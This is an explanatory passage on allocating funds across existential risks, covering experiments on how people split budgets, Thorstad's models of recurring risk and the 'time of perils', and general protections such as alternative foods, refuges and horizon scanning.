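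In the first experiment, people spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if one hazard gets everything and 1.10 if all three get equal shares. The optimal allocations averaged 0.83, roughly a 68/22/10 split, while people's averaged 1.03, roughly 50/30/20. The comparison may exaggerate the bias, because it has one data point per task rather than per person. If the researchers averaged people's allocations before measuring entropy, the averaging alone would have made the allocations look more even. For example, if one person puts everything on one hazard and another person puts everything on a second, their average is an equal split between the two.

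People also gave too little to the hazards that humanity was least likely to survive. To measure this, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule of thumb in which people weigh survival chances and addressability separately instead of dividing one by the other. Each hazard gets a score:

score = −(weight on survival) × (its share of the total s) + (weight on addressability) × (its share of the total a)

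The rule gives more money to hazards with higher scores. It reproduces the optimal allocations with a weight of 3.63 on survival chances and 2.98 on addressability, and people's allocations with weights of 0.97 on survival chances and 2.39 on addressability. So people gave addressability about four-fifths of its optimal weight, but gave survival chances only about a quarter of theirs.

Participants may have found the arithmetic too hard, so the second experiment tried two other ways of presenting the same tasks. One described each hazard by the chance of avoiding it. The other also stated how many times larger that chance would become if the whole budget went to that hazard. This multiplier ranks the hazards in the correct order, so participants could see which one to fund first without doing any division.

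| | First experiment | Chance of avoiding disaster | Same, with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 783 | 797 | 492 |
| Failed the attention check | 35% | 34% | 59% |
| Correlation with optimal allocations | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with fitted rule of thumb | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Weight on survival chances | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Neither version helped. The allocations correlated strongly with those in the first experiment (0.83 and 0.90) and matched the optimal ones less well than before. Elga and colleagues also report that average allocations did not differ between the versions, but this is weaker evidence than the correlations, because three shares of one budget always average a third.

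Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, found almost the opposite bias. In nine experiments with 3,653 people, success required two independent events, and participants could improve the chance of one of them. If the chances are 20% and 40%, raising the first to 35% or the second to 70% gives the same 14% chance of success. People preferred to improve the less likely event, even when improving the other would have helped slightly more. In a sample of 67 managers, 87% did so. Participants who failed the attention checks tended, if anything, to favour the more likely event.

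The difference may come from the tasks. Lewis and colleagues offered people a single improvement or a choice between two, which draws attention to the weakest point. Elga and colleagues asked people to divide a sum, and other research has found that people tend to spread money evenly among options. Telling planners to worry more about the worst hazard would therefore correct the mistake of spreading money too evenly, but could make people who already focus too much on the worst hazard do so even more.

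Elga and colleagues suggest a way round both. Advisers could show decision-makers several complete allocations of the budget, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of showing them each project with its own risk reduction per dollar. One experiment by Lewis and colleagues gives this some support. The bias towards the weaker part faded when people chose between two complete gambles instead of deciding which part of one gamble to improve.

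Comparing complete allocations also helps when projects come in fixed sizes. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, compare the planner's choice to packing a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that fits. Suppose a planner has $100 million. One project costs $60 million and cuts the total risk by 0.7 percentage points, while two others cost $50 million each and cut it by 0.5 points each. The $60 million project cuts risk the most per dollar, but buying it leaves too little money for either of the others. Buying the other two instead cuts the risk by 1 percentage point.

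The case for complete packages is even stronger when the projects are large enough to affect the whole economy. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider two disasters that would each halve future consumption. Society could prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption. Each project is worth its cost on its own, but paying for one makes people poorer, so giving up another 35% would hurt more, and the best choice is to prevent only one disaster. In another example, with three catastrophes, it is best to prevent only the second and third, even though the first would be the right choice if society could prevent just one. Their model covers disasters that make people poorer, not extinction, and they agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for a few small projects.

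Elga and colleagues acknowledge limits to their experiments. The participants were members of the public, so the results might not hold for policymakers. The hazards were abstract, and nobody knows why people settled on this rule of thumb. The model also assumes linear returns, meaning that the last million dollars spent on a hazard does as much good as the first.

### When the risks are small

In the paper's example task, three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity a 0.08% chance of surviving them all. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader, Vasco Grilo, objected that real extinction risks are far smaller. When risks are small, the gain in overall survival almost equals the sum of the reductions in each risk. If two hazards each carry a 10% risk and a planner cuts both risks by one percentage point, the chance of surviving both rises by 1.8 points,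 close to the sum of 2. Grilo would therefore ignore baseline survival and spend everything on the hazard where a dollar removes the most percentage points of risk.

Elga replied that raising the chance of surviving one hazard by a small amount x raises the chance of surviving both by x times the chance of surviving the other. If the two survival chances are 90% and 99%, a point gained on the more dangerous hazard adds 0.99 points to the chance of surviving both, and a point gained on the safer one adds 0.90, so the first gain is 10% larger. If the chance of surviving the more dangerous hazard were 80%, the first gain would be about 24% larger. But Elga agreed that the difference is modest when every survival chance is above 90%, and noted that Ord makes the same point in an appendix to *The Precipice*.

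Grilo's objection is right for nearly all published estimates. In Ord's table, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point reduces the total risk by only 7% more than cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by one point. On the superforecasters' figures for AI and nuclear war, the difference is 0.3%. Nobody knows the effect of spending on any of these hazards to within 7%, so errors in estimating that effect will outweigh the correction for baseline survival.

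The size of a hazard still matters, mainly because spending cannot remove more risk than the hazard poses. Eliminating the seven smallest risks in Ord's table would do about as much good as reducing AI risk by 3% of its present size.

With small risks and linear returns, the optimal rule usually gives the whole budget to one hazard. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving hazard A and a 97% chance of surviving hazard B. Spending the whole budget on A would raise the first figure by 2 percentage points, and spending it all on B would raise the second by 1.5. The ratios of survival chance to gain are then 45 for A and 64.7 for B. Spending everything on A raises its ratio only to 46, which is still below B's, so B gets nothing. The rule would split the money only if the gain from spending the whole budget on B were between 2.11 and 2.20 points. A would get everything if the gain were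 smaller, and B would if it were larger.

Dividing the money evenly is a worse mistake here than in the earlier example. It would raise the chance of surviving both hazards by 1.65 percentage points, while spending everything on A would raise it by 1.94.

### Why spread the money at all

Few planners would spend their whole budget on one hazard, and diminishing returns are a good reason not to. Planners usually take the cheapest and most effective measures first, so further spending on the same hazard tends to achieve less. For example, another telescope can find only the few large asteroids that astronomers are not already tracking.

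Suppose the whole budget would still reduce the risk from A by 2 points or the risk from B by 1.5, but the first half removes 1.5 points from A or 1.1 from B, and the second half only another 0.5 or 0.4. Giving half to each now raises the chance of surviving both by about 2.5 points, compared with 1.9 for spending everything on A. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use the general rule of dividing the money so that the last dollar spent on each funded hazard does equal good. If it did more good on one of them, moving money there would lower the total risk.

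How far to spread the money depends on how fast returns diminish. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues that in a field with many separate problems, each doubling of resources tends to produce about the same benefit, a pattern called logarithmic returns. If the problems range from very easy to very hard and people solve the easy ones first, the next batch might take ten times the resources of the last without being any more useful. The pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the rest. Some work has nearly linear returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a huge pile of rubbish, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed.

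When risks are small and returns are logarithmic, the value of a little extra work on a hazard is roughly proportional to the size of the risk divided by the total resources it will receive. If each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of every hazard's risk, the best split is in proportion to the risks themselves. With Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, AI would get 74% of the money, pandemics 25% and nuclear war just under 1%. If returns were linear instead, with each dollar removing the same fraction of any hazard's risk, all the money would go to AI.

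The argument for dividing a budget among hazards applies to the world's total spending, but a single donor may still do best by choosing one hazard. A foundation with $1 million can hardly change the returns in a field that receives $1 billion. It should give to whichever hazard gets the least money relative to its risk, and diversify only if its grants are large enough to change which hazard that is.

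Timing also affects the division, because future work will add to what is done now. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that a hazard that might strike early will have received less work by then, so extra work on it now is worth more. Cotton-Barratt compared the value of extra safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years and for AI that arrives in the five decades after that. In one model, which used estimates from colleagues, extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable. In another, where work done now attracts more work later, work on later AI was about one and a half times as valuable. Both models assume logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt warns that the results could change substantially if returns diminish at a different rate.

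### When nobody knows what money will buy

Planners rarely know addressability well. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an earlier post in the same series as *Areas of endeavour*, offers a method for problems whose cost is uncertain by several powers of ten. It assumes that a problem stays unsolved until total spending reaches some unknown threshold, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall in any doubling between a lowest plausible cost x and a highest plausible cost y. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then:

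log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If a safeguard might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, there is a one-in-three chance that $10 million is enough and a two-in-three chance that $100 million is. Each doubling of the budget within that range adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Uncertainty about the cost is therefore a reason to expect diminishing returns, even if the true cost is fixed. If the problem may be impossible to solve, the planner multiplies these chances by the probability that it is solvable. If that probability is 50%, $10 million buys a one-in-six chance of success.

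Sometimes it is worth doing research before dividing the budget. Suppose spending everything on A would certainly remove 1 point of risk, while spending everything on B is equally likely to remove 1.8 points or none. B removes 0.9 points on average, so a planner with no further information would choose A. A planner who could first learn whether B works would remove 1.4 points on average, by choosing B if it works and A if it doesn't. If the risk removed is proportional to spending, that planner could spend up to about 29% of the budget on the research and still do at least as well as by choosing A without it. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett 2017) develops a general method for these calculations that covers uncertainty about both the risks and the measures against them. The method gives an upper limit on the value of research, because real research never removes all the uncertainty.

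The catch-all for unlisted causes is harder to fund than a known problem of unknown difficulty. A planner can pay engineers to work on a safeguard that may cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion, but they can't design one against a hazard that nobody has identified. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen technologies at 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics, so the proportional rule would fund the two equally. But that rule assumes that doubling spending removes the same fraction of each risk, and there is no reason to believe that here. Ord's estimate only sets an upper limit of 3.3 percentage points on the risk that spending could remove.

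The share of the budget that should go to the catch-all category therefore depends on whether measures that work against many causes, such as food stocks, would also work against an unlisted one. If a planner thinks a programme of such measures has a 20% chance of cutting the unforeseen risk by a tenth and an 80% chance of not affecting it, the expected reduction is 0.07 percentage points. A programme of the same cost that reliably cut the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth would remove 0.33 points, five times as much. But the general programme might also reduce the risk from pandemics and nuclear war, and the planner should add those reductions before comparing the two.

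## What removing one cause is worth while others remain

Preventing one cause of extinction saves humanity only in the futures where nothing else would have killed everyone. In the earlier set of 1,000 versions of the coming century, hazard A would be fatal in 200, hazard B in 100, and both in 20. Eliminating A saves humanity in 180 of A's 200 versions, because B still causes extinction in the other 20. The total risk therefore falls from 28% to 10%, a drop of 18 percentage points, although the probability that A would be fatal is 20%.

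For independent hazards, the general rule is:

gain in survival = stand-alone probability × chance of surviving everything else

"Everything else" includes causes that nobody has listed. If the hazards are not independent, the gain from removing one is the probability that it would be fatal and no other would. In the example of two 10% hazards that share bad governance, removing one raises the chance of survival by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9 if they were independent. If the two hazards always struck together, removing one would not raise the chance of survival at all.

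The disjunctive argument also weakens the case for working on any single hazard. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes Ord's rule that the importance of a risk is usually the amount it contributes to the total risk. A 10% hazard contributes 9 percentage points if the others combine to 10%, but only 1 point if they combine to 90%.

Each removal also makes the next one more valuable. With four independent hazards of 50% each, humanity's chance of survival is 6.25%. Eliminating the hazards one by one raises it to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%, so the first removal adds about 6 percentage points and the last adds 50. Ord notes in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, which Elga cited, that the effect is slight when all the risks are small. With four hazards of 1% each, the first removal adds 0.97 points and the last adds 1. On the figures in Ord's table, eliminating the 10% risk from AI would add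 9.1 points. Within a single century, then, the other hazards reduce the value of removing any one of them by less than a fifth.

### When the danger returns every century

The other hazards matter much more once the calculation runs past 2100, because people who survive this century must also survive the next. The philosopher David Thorstad builds on this in *High risk, low reward* (2023) to argue that a high estimate of existential risk usually weakens the case for giving astronomical value to reducing that risk today. Supporters of that case think reducing the risk is worth far more than fighting poverty or disease, because so many future lives depend on it. Many of them also put the risk this century at around 20% and assume that such a high figure helps their case.

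The argument starts from a simple model that Ord had developed. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same total risk, r, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries in a row is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

A shortcut gives the same formula. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects as before, which are worth V. So V = (1 − r)(v + V), which rearranges to V = v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth 4v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

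Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v + V, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore:

fr × v/r = fv

In this model, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% raises the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v, and halving it from 2% to 1% raises the value from 49v to 49.5v, so both gain half a century's worth of value. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger but protects a shorter expected future, and the two effects balance exactly. Even eliminating all risk for a century gains only v.

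The same percentage-point cut in risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points gains 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% per century, but 0.005v if it is 20%.

By the same reasoning, if no two hazards would be fatal in the same century, eliminating a hazard of probability b for this century gains v × b/r, which is v times the hazard's share of the total risk. On Ord's figures, that is 0.53v for AI and 0.005v for nuclear war. A bigger catch-all lowers every other hazard's share. If the risk from unforeseen technologies were 20% instead of 3.3%, the table would sum to 35.7%, and eliminating AI risk for a century would gain only 0.28v. So if many causes are missing from the list, the case for work on each known cause is weaker, provided the missing causes threaten later centuries as well.

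The total risk hardly affects which hazard to fund first, because a percentage point removed from any hazard this century is worth the same v/r. It mainly affects how preventing extinction compares with other uses of money, such as health care for people alive now.

### Removing a hazard for good

Some measures might reduce the risk for longer than a century. If the risk fell permanently from 20% per century to 10%, the future would be worth 9v instead of 4v, and if it fell to 1%, the future would be worth 99v. In the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, titotal used the first case to show that even if an AI system permanently halved all extinction risk, the result would be good but not astronomical.

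Applying the formula to Ord's table shows how much the remaining hazards reduce the value of removing one. The figures assume that the table's risks would otherwise recur every century, which Ord doesn't expect, and that all of them are risks of extinction.

| Eliminated for good | Remaining risk per century | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0% | 4.3v |
| AI | 9.0% | 10v |
| AI and engineered pandemics | 5.7% | 17v |
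| AI, engineered pandemics and "other" human-made risks | 3.7% | 26v |
| All of these and "unforeseen" human-made risks | 0.3% | 311v |

Within one century, removing several small risks together adds little more value than the sum of the gains from removing each alone. Across many centuries it adds far more, because the value of the future is roughly v/r and about doubles each time the remaining risk r is halved. Permanently eliminating one hazard is therefore worth most if the others are eliminated too. The last step in the table adds the most only because it comes last. Eliminating the risk from AI first raises the value by only 6v, but eliminating it last of the four would raise the value from 8.7v to 311v.

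Thorstad doubts that anyone can reduce the risk permanently. Institutions founded today might lower it for a few centuries, but on this model, eliminating all risk for N centuries gains only N times v. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century would gain five-ninths of v, and cutting it by nine-tenths would gain 45v.

### Small reductions over a billion years

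Many estimates of what is at stake don't account for the other causes of extinction that would remain. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at a time for another billion years, which makes about 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the reduction is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any point in ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be no more than about 2 in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many worried researchers give for this century. People alive today have little control over the risk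 beyond the next century or two.

That objection is strong if the risk will otherwise stay high, but it fails if humanity already has a fair chance of lasting. If humanity has a 10% chance of surviving the full billion years, lowering this century's risk by less than ten millionths of a percentage point would achieve what Bostrom described. So the two disagree more about what happens to the total risk after this century than about arithmetic.

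The objection has practical consequences for work on single hazards. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the extinction risk from biology by 1% of its existing level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of 10 billion. In one of their three models, this cost $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad added the other hazards to the same model:

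| Cost per year of life saved | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Biological risk falls in every century | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 |
| Biological risk falls this century only | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

The biological risk is the same throughout the table, but raising the total risk from 1% to 20% makes the same programme 20 times as expensive per year of life if it works for one century, and about 400 times as expensive if it works permanently. Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars, so at some of these prices the programme could still be worth funding by that standard. The figures leave out smaller outbreaks that the money might prevent.

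Assuming that later centuries are more valuable than this one strengthens the case for reducing risk, by an amount that depends on how fast value grows. At a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.1v if every century has equal value. It gains 0.5v if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, 4.5v if it grows with the square and 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in all directions. If value grows exponentially by 25% or more per century, or about 0.2% a year, the expected value summed over all centuries is infinite. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible, since at 2.1% a year income per person would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Slower exponential growth would take longer to reach equally absurd figures.

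Growth through space settlement is easier to defend, but it still requires a low total risk. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models people settling the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, a project to reduce extinction risk does more good than global health spending only if the total risk is below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad gives each colony a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

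### The time of perils

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay the same. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through this period, the risk might fall to a very low level and stay there.

*High risk, low reward* works out what this would change. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and s per century ever after. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains:

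fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is never more than v. The second can be enormous. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, and then by the value of the safe future. With a 20% risk during the time of perils, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
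|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

For removing one cause to be worth a lot, the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

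The later risk in the table is the risk from all causes together. Solving AI and engineered pandemics would not end the time of perils if some other technology still carried a 3% risk per century. Ord puts the natural risk alone at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which accounts for all of the 0.01% in the bottom row. To reach that row, people would have to reduce the human-made risk to almost nothing, including the risk from inventions nobody has yet imagined, and keep it there for thousands of centuries. That would require either an end to dangerous discoveries or a society able to handle whatever it discovers. The catch-all for unforeseen risks is probably the hardest part, because nobody can confirm that it is empty.

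Thorstad thinks the usual reason for believing that present risk is high makes this harder to accept. If people are in danger because their technology has become so powerful, more powerful technology should put them in more danger. The paper considers three reasons to expect less danger instead.

One argument that the risk will fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as people do when they grow up. Thorstad finds the mechanism vague and the likely effect too small. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of their governments does now. For a country with 5% of the world's people, the increase would be twentyfold, which is still far short of the factor of hundreds or thousands by which the argument needs the risk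 to fall.

The economic argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. In his 2020 model, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas the most feared hazards come from technology. Safety research can also create danger, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. The model also describes what an ideally managed society would do, but each country has an incentive to leave paying for global safety to the others.

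Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up a tiny share of the estimated risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI that had taken over the Earth, and he suspects that an engineered disease could reach them. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years, which makes the time of perils too long.

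These answers are fairly convincing about the three arguments, but they leave out a fourth, that AI could end the time of perils by managing every other risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote. A reader of Harris's summary, posting as Larks, called it the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. titotal replied that a single paper could not settle the whole debate about AI, and that an AI that removes nearly all risk forever was wishful thinking. Another reader, Gerald Monroe, pointed out that AI might itself remain a danger in every century.

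Wei Dai instead questioned the assumption of constant risk, asking what could plausibly keep the chance of extinction at 10% per century for ever. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly every technology that physics allows, it will meet no new dangers and can build defences against the ones it knows. The risk could then stay high only if some threat had no practical defence, and Wei Dai put the chance of that at perhaps 20%. This argument is the best answer to the problem of unlisted causes, because it explains why the catch-all might eventually shrink to almost nothing. But it does not show that this would happen within a few centuries, and a civilisation would first have to survive all the discoveries along the way.

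### A small chance of lasting safety

A more recent reply does not depend on the time of perils being likely. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that anyone who sees a reasonable chance of risk falling close to zero should still value risk reduction enormously. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk can fall that low, and a 10% chance that people saved from one hazard will survive the others until it does. Preventing the hazard is then 100 times less valuable than if both were certain. But the blogger thinks the future could contain 10⁵² happy people, so even a hundredth of the value would be vast.

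The point holds in Thorstad's own model. Suppose a planner is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and sees a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.1v in the first case and about 16,000v in the second, for an expected gain of about 160v. A planner who averaged the risks before using the formula would miss nearly all of this, because most of the expected value comes from the safest futures.

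The conclusion then rests on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. If the chance of lasting safety were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1%, it would add only 0.16v. In the comments, mhendric objected that the case for reducing risk now needs extra premises that many donors don't accept, such as a technology that can eliminate all other dangers. Arepo thought the chance of a payoff usually falls as the payoff grows. Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to a possible infinite future, but Arepo pointed out that if a small chance of infinite value gives one option infinite expected value, the same is true of every option. The argument from finite numbers is much stronger. It shows that high risk this century isn't enough to make prevention only a modest priority, but not how large a priority prevention should be.

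If the long-term future matters this much, its quality matters too. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the extinction risk from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero but permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. If a surviving civilisation without the world government is worth 100 units, removing the risk adds 1 unit of expected value and the lasting damage subtracts 5. Other extinction risks reduce both figures in the same proportion, so the loss still exceeds the gain.

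The essay also argues that decisions made this century, especially about who controls advanced AI, could lock in laws and institutions for an extremely long time. If so, Thorstad is too quick to assume that people today can hardly affect distant centuries. But an arrangement that lasts that long could just as easily preserve a high risk as a low one.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Martin and Pindyck found that when disasters make people poorer instead of killing everyone, facing a second disaster can make preventing the first more valuable. In the earlier example of two disasters that would each halve future consumption, society would give up as much as 33% of its consumption to prevent one if it faced only that one, but 40% if it faced both. This is because people who expect to be poorer place a higher value on what they have left. A second hazard has the opposite effect when the disasters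 would cause extinction, because no one would be left to use what was saved.

Preventing both disasters is worth 60% of consumption, not 80%. After giving up 40% to prevent the first, society has 60% left and would pay at most another 20 points, or a third of what remains, to prevent the second. A third is less than the 35% it would cost, so the best choice in the example is to prevent only one. Martin and Pindyck sum up the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply", with both measured by their effect on people's welfare.

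Assessing disasters one at a time can also mislead when each is small, if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces a large number of identical threats, would pay 2% of consumption to prevent any one, and can prevent each for 1.5%. A planner who assessed them one at a time would prevent them all. Martin and Pindyck calculate that society should prevent only 17, or only 6 if each further loss of consumption hurts people much more than the last.

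The argument for leaving some disasters alone has little force for extinction at present levels of spending. According to Ord, the world spends less on preventing existential catastrophe than on ice cream, so paying to reduce one more hazard would hardly make people poorer. The argument would begin to matter if protection against each hazard cost several per cent of the world's income.

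## Protection that does not depend on knowing the cause

Nobody can design a vaccine or a treaty against a hazard that nobody has thought of. But many causes would kill people in only a few ways. A nuclear war, an asteroid and a volcanic eruption could all starve people by blocking sunlight, so a way of producing food in the dark would help after any of them, and also after an unlisted disaster that darkened the sky. Measures like this, which lower the risk from many hazards including unlisted ones, are called general-purpose protection.

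If part of the total risk comes from unlisted causes, work on the listed ones can't remove that part. Some effort should therefore go to measures that work whatever the cause, provided they would reduce the unlisted risk by enough to be worthwhile. They might not, because an unlisted hazard could kill people in a way that no existing measure guards against.

### Why people prefer narrow defences

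Yudkowsky suggests that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent China from waging war with nanotechnology than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from anyone. The general threat is less vivid, but the defence against it is more useful because it does not depend on who attacks. He thinks it would be better still to make humanity harder to wipe out by any means.

A 1993 experiment shows the same preference on a small scale. Business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. The average was $17.19 among those offered cover for the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip. Students would pay the least for the whole-trip policy, even though it included both flights.

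Governments may make the same mistake. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained, both before and after the 2005 hurricane in New Orleans, that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism, which took resources away from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. Emergency services are easier to justify than protection against extinction, though, because their benefits are visible every year.

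### Food without sunlight

The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce have proposed making food from things that don't need fresh sunlight, such as dead trees and natural gas. Mushrooms grow on wood, enzymes can turn wood fibre into sugar, and some bacteria feed on natural gas and produce protein. Companies already make bacterial protein, but in tiny amounts compared with what farms produce. After a disaster, people would have to build enough factories before their stored food ran out.

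Keeping a few people alive would take little food. Ten thousand people could live for ten years on about 22,500 tonnes of grain, roughly what the world harvests in four minutes, averaged over the year. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015) points out that grain stores, livestock, fish and wild animals would remain after crops failed. He warns that survivors might fight over this food, or share it so evenly that no one had enough to survive. New food sources would therefore reduce the risk of extinction mainly by making hunger and fighting less severe.

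These measures could save far more people from famine than from extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one model in which a nuclear war between India and Pakistan kills over 2 billion people, although modellers disagree about how much soot the war would produce.

Factory food would also help if a pathogen destroyed crops instead of people, a possibility ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions. It would do little against a pathogen that killed people directly, and a hostile AI could destroy the factories. In Ord's table, nuclear war, eruptions and asteroids together contribute only 0.11 percentage points of risk, so even perfect protection against famine could remove no more than that from these three causes. It might also reduce the unlisted risk and the indirect effects of war.

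### Refuges

Some researchers want to build refuges, places designed to keep a group of people alive through a global catastrophe so they can rebuild afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson argued that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances of surviving a range of disasters.

Beckstead is sceptical of refuges. A refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. He went through the usual list of hazards and found few that met the last two conditions. A runaway AI or a physics disaster would probably kill the people in the refuge too. Earthquakes and hurricanes would leave plenty of survivors elsewhere. Climate change and exploding stars would do damage that lasted too long for people to wait out.

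Only two hazards, a pathogen designed to kill everyone and a cobalt bomb, seemed at all likely to leave a refuge's occupants as the sole survivors of a period of intense destruction. A cobalt bomb is a hypothetical nuclear weapon that would spread unusually long-lasting fallout. Radioactive cobalt loses half its strength about every five years, so an eighth would remain after 16 years, while most shelters hold no more than about a year's food. But there is no public record of anyone building one, and the fallout probably wouldn't spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

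The world also has accidental refuges. Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. In 2014 the United States had 59 nuclear submarines. Their crews typically numbered over 100 and could stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already know how to live without industry.

These groups make extinction less likely, but a new refuge could still reduce the risk further. Suppose that in some catastrophe there is a 95% chance that at least one existing group survives, and a new refuge would have an independent 60% chance of surviving. Building it would cut the chance of extinction in that catastrophe from 5% to 2%. However, anything that reached every submarine, bunker and remote tribe would probably reach the refuge too. If the refuge had only a 10% chance of surviving when all the others failed, the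 chance of extinction would fall only to 4.5%.

The philosopher Karim Jebari has argued that refuges would help against unforeseen hazards, much as engineers use barriers to contain many kinds of failure. Beckstead replies that refuges would help so little in known cases of intense destruction that people should expect the same of unforeseen ones. He thinks a secret, well-stocked refuge might help if survivors elsewhere were fighting over food, but he would rather fund biosecurity, nuclear security and tests of ways to expand food production quickly. His expectation about unforeseen catastrophes is a sensible default, but he considered only one catastrophe at a time. Extinction may be more likely to come from several together, and a refuge might protect a small group until the last of them had passed.

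Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra are more hopeful, concluding in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015) that refuges "show much promise". They consider designs that don't depend on the Earth's surface. The occupants could make food by chemical synthesis and remove waste heat through pipes if the refuge were near running groundwater or in ice. A refuge in space would cost much more, but it could share costs with scientific or commercial missions. Better engineering would help the occupants survive, but it wouldn't resolve Beckstead's doubt about whether other people would survive anyway.

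A refuge can also be an ordinary region that closes its borders. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* draws lessons from China and Western Australia, which both tried hard to keep COVID-19 out. While the paper was under review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia decided to reopen its borders. Both places bought time, which is valuable if a vaccine is on the way. Closing borders doesn't help if the pathogen has already spread everywhere.

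### Early warning

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for hazards that nobody has listed yet. A government might ask specialists every year what new work in their field could go badly wrong. Unlike food stocks and refuges, horizon scanning can identify a new hazard so that people can try to prevent it. The warning about mirror bacteria came early enough for prevention. Scanning is less likely to catch secret work or accidental discoveries such as the deadly mousepox virus.

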